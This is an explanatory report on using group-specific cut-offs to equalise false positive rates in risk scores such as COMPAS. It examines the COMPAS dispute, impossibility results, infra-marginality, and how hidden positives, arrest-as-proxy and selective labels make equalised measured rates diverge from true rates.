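# Equalising false positive rates with group-specific thresholds when the labels are wrong or missing

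## What are false positive rates, group thresholds and labels?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have some later outcome, such as a new arrest or a loan default. Lenders use risk scores when deciding whether to approve loans. Judges in the United States use them soon after an arrest, when deciding whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail while the case proceeds. This decision, called pretrial release, is the running example. Because the judge has to say yes or no, somebody picks a cut-off, and every defendant who scores above it is flagged as "high risk". Police later either arrest the defendant again or don't.

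Decisions based on a score can be wrong more often in one group than in another. A common fix, called threshold adjustment, keeps the score but gives each group its own cut-off so that the error rates are equal. Measuring the errors and choosing the cut-offs both require validation data, which are past cases with recorded outcomes, or labels. If the labels are wrong or exist for only some people, the adjustment may equalise something other than the intended error rates.

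### Reading a two-by-two table

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from the company Northpointe, since renamed Equivant. It runs from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida has used it mainly for pretrial release. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods page of a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation, compares the scores of people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 with their arrests over the next two years. A score of 5 or more counts as a flag. For Black defendants the counts were:

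| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |

A positive is a person with the adverse outcome, and a negative is a person without it. Both words describe the outcome, not the flag or whether the outcome is good. The table has 1,901 positives and 1,795 negatives. The false positives are the 805 negatives with a flag, and the false positive rate is their share of all negatives, 805 out of 1,795, or 44.9%. The true positive rate is the share of positives with a flag, 1,369 out of 1,901, or 72.0%. The false negative rate is the share of positives without a flag, the remaining 28.0%. The base rate is the share of positives among everyone in the table, here 51%.

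The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the chance that a flag is wrong. Both have the same numerator, the 805 flagged Black defendants who had no new arrest. The false positive rate divides that number by all Black defendants with no new arrest, while the chance that a flag is wrong divides it by all 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged. A flag was therefore wrong 37% of the time and right 63% of the time, and the 63% is called the positive predictive value. Much of the argument about COMPAS is over which denominator matters.

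For white defendants, the false positive rate was 23.5% (349 out of 1,488), the true positive rate was 52.3% and the base rate was 39%. So among defendants who were not later arrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the term predictive equality for equal false positive rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates as well as equal false positive rates, and equal opportunity, which requires equal error rates only among people with the favourable outcome. If the favourable outcome is "no new arrest", those people are the negatives, and equal opportunity is the same as predictive equality.

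Separate cut-offs can bring the two false positive rates together. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate, a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6. The higher cut-off takes flags away from some Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, and also from some who would not, so the true positive rate falls along with the false positive rate. (Computing the cut-offs that make the rates match is a separate matter.)

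### The COMPAS dispute

False positive rates were mostly a matter for statisticians until 2016, when ProPublica reported a rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest who had a low score, was 48% for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that the flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since it was right for 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants. This kind of equality is called predictive parity. Other critics pointed to calibration, which means that defendants with the same score are rearrested at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS was approximately calibrated. ProPublica answered that this was the customer's view of the tool, and that things looked very different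 to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals. Some critics also thought a cut-off of 4 was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that raising it to 7 still leaves a large gap in error rates.

Both sides had their arithmetic right, and no adjustment of the score could have satisfied them both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet three conditions together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The score must be calibrated within each group, the two groups' negatives must have the same average score, and so must their positives. Chouldechova proved that if a single imperfect flag has the same positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot share both a false positive rate and a false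 negative rate. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a pair of invented tables in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. Of 1,000 women on parole, 500 fail; of 1,500 men, 1,000 fail. The false positive and false negative rates are both 40% for each sex. The tool therefore flags 500 women, 200 of them wrongly, and 800 men, 200 of them wrongly. A flag is wrong 40% of the time for women and 25% of the time for men, purely because a larger share of the men fail.

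This leaves more room than the usual slogan ("you can't have both") suggests, because it does not rule out equal false positive rates taken alone. Chouldechova gives the identity that links the quantities, where *p* is the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If both groups must have a PPV of 59%, the identity implies that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. The tool would then miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend. Separate cut-offs let the PPVs differ, which loses much less accuracy. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable, at least in some cases.

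Her reason is that unequal false positive rates can lead to unequal penalties. If every flagged defendant gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum, then among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With the Broward rates and a gap of one year, Black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

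The philosopher Robert Long disagrees. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), he argues that a fair procedure properly weighs the risk of a wrong decision for each person, and that it does so through the choice of threshold. When a score is calibrated and base rates differ, judges can equalise false positive rates only by detaining some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same predicted risk of rearrest. On this view, a gap in false positive rates results mostly from the difference in base rates, and closing it for its own sake does not make decisions fairer. The disagreement is over whether a flagged person who would have stayed out of trouble has a complaint when such people in another group are flagged less often, or only when the threshold applied to that person was wrong. Mathematics won't settle that question. The base rates, the calibration and the false positive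 rates are all calculated from the same column of arrest records.

### Three ways a label can fail

A person lands in one row of the table or the other because of a record. The true label is what actually happened, or what would have happened if the judge had released the defendant. The recorded label is whatever the data file contains. Counting with recorded labels gives a measured false positive rate; the true false positive rate needs true labels. Any mismatch between recorded and true labels is label noise, and label noise whose rate or direction differs between groups is label bias. (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use "label bias" a little more broadly, for any systematic error in measuring the outcome.)

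Sometimes the record is wrong. ProPublica matched COMPAS scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and clerks had mistyped some of these. In a random sample of 400 cases, 15 were matched incorrectly, an error rate of 3.75%, give or take 1.8 points. If a new arrest is filed under a misspelt name, the defendant appears in the data as not rearrested. Such a person is a hidden positive, someone who had the adverse outcome but is recorded as not having had it. If the defendant was also flagged, the table counts a false positive even though the flag was right.

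Some flaws in a dataset hardly change the false positive and false negative rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in assembling the Broward file that left it with too large a share of recidivists. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, so the base rates given above are probably too high. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change because each is a share within one row, and including too many people from that row has little effect on its shares.

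A record can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A judge worried about public safety wants to know whether the defendant will commit another crime, but the file shows only whether police arrested the defendant again. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures from 2015 showing that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people in the "not rearrested" row did reoffend but were not caught.

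This may matter more for a comparison between groups because police don't catch offenders from every group at the same rate. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined violent offences known to police in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016, limited to incidents with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of offences by white offenders and 42% of offences by Black offenders. The figures were 36% and 19% for robbery, and 73% and 67% for murder.

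Geography explains a good part of this gap. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. For drug crimes, the gap can be in the opposite direction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. So nobody can assume the direction of the bias in advance, and it may well vary by crime and city.

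One caution about carrying these numbers over to COMPAS. Fogliato and colleagues count offences, and the two-by-two table counts people. Someone who commits five robberies in two years gives police five chances to make an arrest, so the share of reoffenders who escape the record is likely smaller than the share of crimes that do. (How much label error it would take to overturn the Broward comparison is something one can calculate.)

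The remaining defect is a missing label. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail until the case ends, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this situation. Its example is a missed court date, which can only occur if the judge grants release. Judges don't choose whom to release at random, so the labelled defendants are not a random sample of all defendants.

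The machine learning researcher Alexander D'Amour met the same problem in lending. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a microlending company whose loan officers had decided the past cases. If the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, D'Amour could check whether the borrower repaid. If the algorithm would have approved a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Pretrial release data have the same gap. Raising one group's cut-off removes flags from people who may include defendants whom judges had kept in jail, and the data don't show what those defendants would have done if released. This gap affects predictive equality because Corbett-Davies and colleagues define it over all defendants who would not have committed a violent crime *if released*, including those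 whom judges did not release.

### Which outcome is "positive"?

From here on, "positive" always means the adverse outcome. Berk and colleagues also use it this way, calling failure on parole the positive because failure is what motivates the risk assessment, though they admit that the choice is arbitrary. Many papers do the opposite. Hardt and colleagues often think of the positive as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan. A false positive is then a defaulter who gets a loan, whereas in this report it is a good borrower whom the bank turns away.

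"Equal false positive rates" can name the opposite criterion if the positive and negative labels are swapped. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, tested a classifier on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with good credit as the positive label. Among applicants with bad credit, it wrongly rated 70% of the married or divorced men and 55% of the women as good, so Verma and Rubin judge that it fails predictive equality. Among applicants with good credit, it wrongly rated 14% of each group as bad. If bad credit is the positive label instead, the false positive rate is 14% for both groups, and the same classifier satisfies predictive equality.

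| Source | "Positive" in the source | Criterion in the source | Criterion when positive = adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett-Davies and colleagues | Would commit a violent crime if released | Predictive equality | Predictive equality |
| Hardt and colleagues | Repays the loan | Equal opportunity | Predictive equality |
| Verma and Rubin | Good credit | Predictive equality | Equal false negative rates |
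| Verma and Rubin | Good credit | Equal opportunity | Predictive equality |

Equalised odds needs no translation, because it demands equality among positives and among negatives alike, and swapping the two names changes nothing.

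## How do group-specific thresholds equalise false positive rates?

The analyst needs only each person's score, group and recorded outcome in the validation data to choose a cut-off for each group. Most later work builds on Hardt and colleagues' version of this method. We assume for now that every label is correct.

### One curve for each group

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. A score estimates each defendant's chance of rearrest as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The score is calibrated in both groups, so, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% are later rearrested.

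| Score | A, not rearrested | A, rearrested | B, not rearrested | B, rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 20 | 378 | 42 |
| 30% | 140 | 60 | 210 | 90 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| 70% | 60 | 140 | 30 | 70 |
| 90% | 20 | 180 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 700 | 300 |

If the court flags everyone who scores 50% or more, it flags 180 of A's 500 negatives and 112 of B's 700. The false positive rates are 36% and 16%. To see what other cut-offs would do, the analyst works out both rates for each of them:

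| Flag at or above | A, false positive rate | A, true positive rate | B, false positive rate | B, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 36% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 70% | 16% | 64% | 4.6% | 29% |
| 50% | 36% | 84% | 16% | 56% |
| 30% | 64% | 96% | 46% | 86% |

A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis at each threshold. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the court flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. A higher curve means the score separates positives from negatives better.

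Predictive equality requires a point on each group's curve with the same false positive rate, so the two points lie on one vertical line. Here a cut-off of 70% for A and 50% for B gives both groups a false positive rate of 16%. The higher cut-off for A removes flags from the 200 people in A who score 50%. Half of them would not have stayed out of trouble, so A's true positive rate drops from 84% to 64%.

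Once the analyst has chosen a common false positive rate, each group's cut-off is the score that this share of the group's negatives exceed. The positives matter only for choosing the common rate, because a lower rate means fewer wrongly flagged people but more missed positives, and someone has to decide how bad each mistake is. Hardt and colleagues show that the loss of the best solution is a convex function of the rate being equalised. The loss falls to a minimum and then rises, so a computer can find the minimum quickly by repeatedly discarding part of the range.

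One fixed cut-off per group is enough if the ROC curves are continuous, but a coarse score leaves gaps in them. For example, to give both invented groups a false positive rate of 20%, the court would have to flag everyone in A who scores above 50% and a random fifth of those who score exactly 50%. In B, it would have to flag everyone who scores above 30% and a random 13% or so of those who score exactly 30%. COMPAS has only ten values, so matching the rates exactly would usually require some random selection at the cut-off too.

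### Why equalised odds may need a bigger lottery

Equalised odds requires the two groups to have equal true positive rates as well as equal false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 16%, A's true positive rate is 64% and B's is 56%. Apart from their endpoints, the groups' ROC curves cross only at a false positive rate of about 1%, where the court would identify 11% of the positives, too few to be much use.

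Hardt and colleagues get round this by randomising. If the court tosses a coin to decide which of two cut-offs to apply to each person, the group's rates fall on the straight line between the two cut-offs' points on the curve. By varying the odds and the cut-offs, the court can reach any point between the diagonal and the curve, as well as any point inside a dent in the curve. This region is part of the curve's convex hull. Randomising cannot move B above its own region, so A's true positive rate has to fall to match B's. One way to do this is to apply the 70% cut-off to a random five-sixths of A's defendants, ignore the scores of the rest, and flag a random 16% of them. A's false positive rate stays at 16% and its true positive rate falls to 56%, the same as B's, because the court has deliberately discarded some of its information about A.

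Sometimes the analyst has only the flags and not the scores behind them. Each group then has a single point instead of a curve. Suppose a group's flag has false positive rate *f* and true positive rate *t*. Let *u* be the chance that a flagged person keeps the flag, and *v* the chance that an unflagged person gets one. The new rates are:

new false positive rate = *uf* + *v*(1 − *f*)

new true positive rate = *ut* + *v*(1 − *t*)

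With two groups there are four probabilities to choose. The true and false positive rates and the expected cost are linear in them, so the best choice solves a linear program, which standard software can do exactly. For the Broward County flags, unless the costs favour flagging everybody or nobody, the solution removes the flag from about one in seven flagged Black defendants and adds one to about one in five unflagged white defendants, all at random. Both groups end up with a false positive rate of 38% and a true positive rate of 62%. A court would probably struggle to defend either random change, which is a good reason to work from the score when it is available, and to ask whether equalised odds is the right goal.

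The two criteria also differ in how much profit a lender can make. Hardt and colleagues tried them on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting any debt left unpaid for at least 90 days as a default. Their imagined lender makes money on people whose chance of default is below 18%. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but it turned away a far larger share of the Black applicants who would not have defaulted than of their white or Asian counterparts. Equal false positive rates earned 92.8%, and equalised odds earned 80.2%. Equalised odds earns less because the score is less predictive for some groups, and the lender has to treat the score as though it were equally poor for every group.

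### In what sense the adjustment is optimal

The Bayes optimal score is a person's true probability of the outcome given everything on record, including group. Hardt and colleagues prove that the best group-specific adjustment of this score has the lowest expected loss of any rule that uses the same information and satisfies equalised odds or equal opportunity. Once the true probability is known, the other details about a person add no information about the outcome, so a lottery among people of the same group and risk could reproduce the error rates of any rule that used those details.

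Real scores are not ideal, so the proof bounds how much worse the adjusted rule can be than the best fair rule. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share above a cut-off may differ between the real score and the ideal one. If *d* is the largest such difference for any group, outcome and cut-off, the adjusted rule's expected loss is at most 2√2 × *d* above that of the best fair rule, with losses on a scale of 0 to 1. The best fair rule may still be poor. Hardt and colleagues recommend trying better features and more data first, with the adjustment as a last resort.

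Equalising the rates this way also requires validation data with no sampling error and a court or lender that knows each person's group. Group records can be wrong as well. If some members of B are recorded in A, the cut-offs equalise the rates of the recorded groups rather than the true groups, and those people get A's cut-off instead of B's. *Equalized Odds Postprocessing under Imperfect Group Information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2020) identifies conditions under which the adjustment reduces the gap despite such errors.

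Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved a version aimed directly at predictive equality. Let *Y* be 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released and 0 otherwise, and let *d*(*X*) be 1 if the court detains a person with characteristics *X*. The court maximises

E[*Y* *d*(*X*)] − *c* E[*d*(*X*)]

where E denotes an average over defendants. The first term counts crimes prevented, and *c* is the cost of one detention measured in crimes. With no fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least *c*. Under predictive equality, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is at least *t*, where *t* depends only on the group. The theorem assumes that risk varies smoothly, with some people at every level between 0 and 1.

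The proof works by swapping who is detained. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 20% risk of committing a violent crime and releases twenty people from the same group with a 60% risk. On average, eight of the ten detainees are false positives. If the court instead detains the twenty and releases the ten, it still has eight false positives on average, but it prevents twelve violent crimes rather than two. Any rule that detains safer members of a group while releasing riskier ones can be improved in this way, so the best rule must be a risk cut-off within each group.

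In 2017 the same researchers estimated the effects of predictive equality in Broward County. They trained a new risk score on 3,377 defendants, using arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome, and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single cut-off gave false positive rates of 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. Equalising the rates raised violent crime among released defendants by an estimated 7% relative to the single cut-off, which would have released 14% of the people detained under the equalised rule. This is a real drawback, though the estimate relies on one county's data and counts only crimes that led to arrest.

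### Is it better to build fairness into the training?

Adjusting cut-offs after training is a simple method, and for years researchers proposed more sophisticated ones that alter the training data or the training itself. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether these work any better. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly American census data with outcomes such as income and employment.

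Some earlier comparisons tested a fair model against group cut-offs applied to a weaker score. Cruz and Hardt correct for this by "unprocessing" the model trained to be fair. They choose whatever group cut-offs make it most accurate, ignoring fairness, which shows how good its underlying score is. Other comparisons tested a method that left a small gap in error rates against an adjustment that left none, which is harder to achieve. So that methods can be compared at the same gap, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted gap. In their illustration, permitting a gap of five percentage points removed the need for a lottery.

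On every dataset, the single most accurate model, once adjusted, matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. In three of the five main census tasks, that model came from a fairness method. Such methods can therefore help by producing a better score, and group cut-offs can then set the level of fairness.

This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The experiments cover tabular data, not images or text, and test equalised odds rather than predictive equality alone. Cruz and Hardt also acknowledge theoretical counterexamples in which adjusting a score afterwards does badly under particular loss functions. They deliberately excluded the COMPAS data, citing biased measurement among other problems. They compare ways of equalising the recorded error rates, taking the records as given.

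Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate rule for a decision-maker who isn't allowed to know a person's group. The rule starts with the ordinary decision and reverses it for selected people. For each person, they divide the effect that a reversal would have on the gap between groups by the model's confidence in the original decision. Reversing the decisions with a large ratio shrinks the gap a lot and loses little accuracy. If the group is known, the rule for equal opportunity becomes a separate cut-off for each group. In either case, the analyst tunes the rule on labelled validation data.

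Cut-offs fitted for one false positive rate also have to be refitted when the court changes its mind about how many people to detain. In *FROC*, Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2025) instead bring the groups' whole ROC curves closer together. They randomise the better-served group's decisions until, at every threshold, the gaps between the groups' true and false positive rates add up to no more than a chosen limit. In their experiments accuracy fell by at most 2%. They prove that the method loses as little area under the curve as possible, but only under conditions on the curves' shape and spacing. They also assume that one curve lies above the other wherever it matters, and they set aside crossings at false positive rates below 20% because practitioners seldom work there. A court might work in that range, since the single cut-off in Broward County gave white defendants a false positive rate of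 14%.

### Objections that do not depend on bad labels

Before any adjustment, the invented court applied the same cut-off to everyone and its score was calibrated, yet the false positive rates were 36% and 16%. The whole gap comes from how risk is distributed in the two groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. In the economist's sense, discrimination happens at the margin, when a court detains a person from one group at a risk level at which it would release a person from another. A false positive rate counts people far above the cut-off as well as those near it, so it can differ between groups when the margin is identical. Even with equal base rates, the false positive rates can differ if risk is more spread out in one group than in the other.

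*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical in which prosecutors begin charging many more Black people with minor drug offences, and the courts release them because they pose little risk of violence. The policy hurts Black communities, but it lowers the false positive rate for Black defendants because it adds true negatives.

They also argue that equal rates can leave both groups worse off. Suppose society would detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent crime. In the Broward data, the best cut-offs with equal false positive rates are 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts the rest of its argument.) The standard is then too strict for white defendants and too lenient for Black defendants, and Black communities bear more of the resulting crime, at least if offenders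 mostly harm people near them. In the journal version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) show more generally that the usual formal definitions of fairness typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning that some other policy does better on every relevant goal.

Because of infra-marginality, I think unequal false positive rates don't prove that a court has applied a double standard.

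Hardt and colleagues describe two situations in which scores, groups and outcomes can have exactly the same statistics, although the score relies on a marker of group membership in one and on wealth in the other. No test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two situations, so Hardt and colleagues offer their criterion as a way to find problems that need a closer look.

They argue that, compared with a single cut-off, equal rates shift some of the burden of an imprecise score from the people it wrongly flags to the lender or court, which has the means to build a better one. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a high false positive rate need not come from poor information. In Broward County, their predictions were slightly more accurate for Black defendants than for white ones. They could even equalise the rates by making the Black defendants' scores barely better than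 random. But they kept everyone's cut-off at 25% in that demonstration. If the court can set a cut-off for each group, making a group's score less informative only lowers its ROC curve and leaves the court with worse decisions, so the court still has an incentive to improve the score.

Long objects to equal false positive rates as a criterion of fairness. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course, and whose B grades are right 80% of the time in both. In Section 1, 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A get a B, a false positive rate of 10%. In Section 2, 4 of the 10 such papers get a B, a rate of 40%. Filbert, a Section 2 student who deserved an A but got a B, complains that he would have been safer in Section 1. Long answers that the teacher would have read his paper the same way there. If the higher rate gives Filbert no reason to wish he were in the other section, he can't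 complain that it is unfair to his group, although he can still complain about the mistake.

Long adds a case in which the criterion gives the wrong result. Suppose a city gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher risk threshold for Black people, so some Black people would get nothing while white people at the same risk got the money. He thinks the intuition that innocent people should all face the same odds comes from lotteries, where the organisers already know who is innocent, whereas a judge does not.

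The argument is persuasive about Filbert, since being in Section 2 did not affect his paper, but race is a harder case. A Black defendant might reasonably think that if he were white, he would have had fewer prior arrests and so a lower score. Long's comparison changes only the group and holds the score fixed, so his argument about race depends on whether that is the right comparison. He does accept that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Detaining a large share of a community's harmless members may do damage that grows with the share, which would justify a higher cut-off for that community. However, the harm would be the justification, and the cut-off it supports would not necessarily equalise the rates.

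The most obvious objection is that people with the same score get different treatment. After the adjustment in the invented example, the court detains the 160 people in B who score 50% and releases the 200 in A who score the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues regard a single standard for everyone as an important kind of equality in its own right. One reply is that a single cut-off is fair only if mistakes harm everyone equally, and Long himself thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities. Another is that the same score means the same risk only if the score is calibrated to what people actually do. Long suspects that COMPAS scores are not, because COMPAS predicts arrests.

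### Where the method reads a label

Hardt and colleagues warn that the recorded outcome "might in itself be unreliable or biased". How much this matters depends on which steps use the recorded outcome.

| Step | Does it read a label? |
|---|---|
| Train the score | Yes, in the training data |
| Divide the validation data by group | No, only the group record |
| Pick out each group's negatives | Yes |
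| Choose the common false positive rate | Yes, to count both kinds of mistake |
| Place each group's cut-off among its negatives' scores | Only through the choice of negatives and of the common rate |
| Match true positive rates, for equalised odds | Yes, the positives' labels as well |
| Apply the cut-offs to new people | No, only score and group |
| Check the error rates afterwards | Yes, in new data |

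For predictive equality at a given false positive rate, the labels affect the cut-offs after training only by determining whose scores go into each group's list of negatives.

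## What happens to the equalised rates when recorded labels are wrong?

Wrong labels cause two kinds of error, which have very different effects. They can wrongly add someone to a group's list of negatives, such as a reoffender the police never caught, or wrongly leave someone off it, such as a person arrested for a crime someone else committed.

Suppose for now that the mistakes are unrelated to the score. In other words, among people in the same group with the same true outcome, high scorers are as likely to have a wrong label as low scorers. The score stays fixed too, although bad labels in the training data could also damage the score. (People with no recorded outcome at all are a separate problem.)

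### Hidden positives on the list of negatives

Let *r* be the share of a group's recorded negatives who are really hidden positives. The remaining 1 − *r* are true negatives, and the court flags them at the true false positive rate. The hidden positives did reoffend, and the police missed them for reasons unrelated to their scores, so the court flags them as often as it flags any other reoffender. That is the true positive rate. The measured false positive rate is the weighted average:

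measured FPR = (1 − *r*) × true FPR + *r* × true TPR

Subtracting the true rate from both sides gives the size of the error:

measured FPR − true FPR = *r* × (true TPR − true FPR)

If the score is better than random, its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate, so hidden positives raise the measured false positive rate. The error is larger when the score is better. A perfect score has a true false positive rate of zero, but its measured rate would be *r*, and all of its apparent false positives would be correctly flagged reoffenders. The measured true positive rate stays correct because the recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones.

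Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which 20% of people have the disease. The older test detects half of them and never gives a false alarm. When the new test is judged against it, the measured detection rate is correct at 80%, but the measured false alarm rate is 17.8%. One in nine of the people the older test clears is ill, so by the identity the true false alarm rate is 10%.

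The opposite mistake is to record true negatives as positives. Suppose a group has 600 true negatives, the court flags 20% of them, and 150 of the 600, chosen at random, are recorded as rearrested. The remaining 450 are a random sample of the 600, so the court has still flagged about 20% of them. The measured false positive rate is therefore about right, even if such mistakes are far more common in one group than in the other. The measured true positive rate is too low, because the recorded positives include true negatives.

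Equal measured false positive rates imply equal true rates if each group's recorded negatives are all true negatives, sampled independently of the score. This generally fails when some recorded negatives are actually positive. Equal measured rates then imply equal true rates only if the error, *r* × (true TPR − true FPR), is the same in both groups, where *r* is the share of a group's recorded negatives that are actually positive.

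### An adjustment that creates a gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 400 positives and 600 negatives, and the court's rule has a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both, so no correction is needed. But B's records list 100 of its positives as negatives, which gives B 700 recorded negatives. The rule flags 120 of the 600 true negatives and 70 of the 100 mislabelled positives, so B's measured false positive rate is 190 out of 700, or 27%.

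An analyst who trusts the records will conclude that the rule is unfair to B, and will raise B's cut-off until the measured rate is 20%. The result could look like this:

| | A | B before the adjustment | B after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged true negatives | 120 of 600 (20%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 81 of 600 (13.5%) |
| Flagged true positives | 280 of 400 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 236 of 400 (59%) |
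| Flagged hidden positives | None hidden | 70 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| Measured false positive rate | 20% | 190 of 700 (27%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |

The recorded rates now match, but the true rates are 20% for A and 13.5% for B. This 6.5-point gap is an example of residual unfairness, the difference in true error rates that remains after an adjustment that looks exact on the validation data. Here the adjustment created the whole gap. The exact figures depend on B's ROC curve, but if the curve has the usual concave shape, B's true false positive rate must lie between 11.7% and 14.7%. Members of A who would have stayed out of trouble are therefore more likely to be flagged than their counterparts in B, only because the records for A are complete.

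The analyst could instead lower A's cut-off until A's measured rate reaches 27%. That would also be worse for A, because it would wrongly flag about 43 more of its members. Checking the result on fresh data wouldn't reveal the problem if those records have the same gaps.

Hidden positives favour the group that has more of them, at least when it comes to wrongful flags, because every missed reoffender with a flag is counted as a false positive. This inflates the group's measured rate, so equalising the measured rates leaves it with a lower true false positive rate than the other group, if the two are otherwise alike. If the police catch white drug sellers less often than Black ones, as the Seattle research found, white defendants have more hidden positives and Black defendants end up with the higher true rate. The reverse happens if the police miss more Black offenders, as the national figures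 for robbery suggest.

Equalised odds does a different kind of damage, because it can require the court to make worse decisions about A. On the recorded labels, the score has a true positive rate of 70% in both groups but a false positive rate of 20% in A and 27% in B, so it looks less accurate for B. To satisfy equalised odds without moving B's cut-off, the court would have to use the kind of lottery described earlier to raise A's false positive rate to 27%. It would then wrongly flag 43 more people and catch no additional reoffenders.

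Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove an extreme result. If two groups are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has random mistakes in both directions, a single classifier trained to have equal true positive rates on the recorded labels becomes useless, because it flags positives and negatives at the same rate. This happens because some of the noisy group's recorded positives are really negatives. If the classifier flags actual positives at the same rate in both groups, and does the same for actual negatives, its measured true positive rates can match only if those two rates are equal.

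Separate cut-offs avoid this collapse, because the court can move one group's cut-off without moving the other's. But the harm to the correctly labelled group is similar, and Wang and colleagues also found it in real data. They used the Adult dataset of American census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's unchanged. Adding the fairness constraint lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men.

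### Why equal noise rates are not enough

It is tempting to think that the adjustment is safe as long as the police miss the same share of offenders in each group. However, the identity depends on *r*, the share of recorded negatives who are hidden positives, and *r* depends on the base rate as well. If *p* is the base rate and the records miss a share *m* of the positives, then

*r* = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

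A group with more positives has more of them to hide and fewer true negatives to hide them among.

In the invented groups from the ROC example, half of A's defendants and 30% of B's were rearrested, and cut-offs of 70% for A and 50% for B gave both groups a false positive rate of 16%. Suppose those outcomes are the truth, but the records miss a quarter of the positives in each group. A then has 125 hidden positives among 625 recorded negatives, and B has 75 among 775. The measured false positive rates are 25.6% for A and 19.9% for B, although the true rates are identical. If the court raises A's cut-off until the measured rates match, A's true false positive rate falls to about 11.5% while B's stays at 16%.

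Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that correctly classifies 80% of positives and 80% of negatives, and judged it against labels that are right 90% of the time. When 10% of cases are positive, its measured false positive rate is 21%, close to the true 20%. With the same classifier and label error rate, the measured rate works out to 23% when 30% of cases are positive, and 32% when 70% are. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern in medicine, where the error in the measured false positive rate rises steeply as the disease becomes more common.

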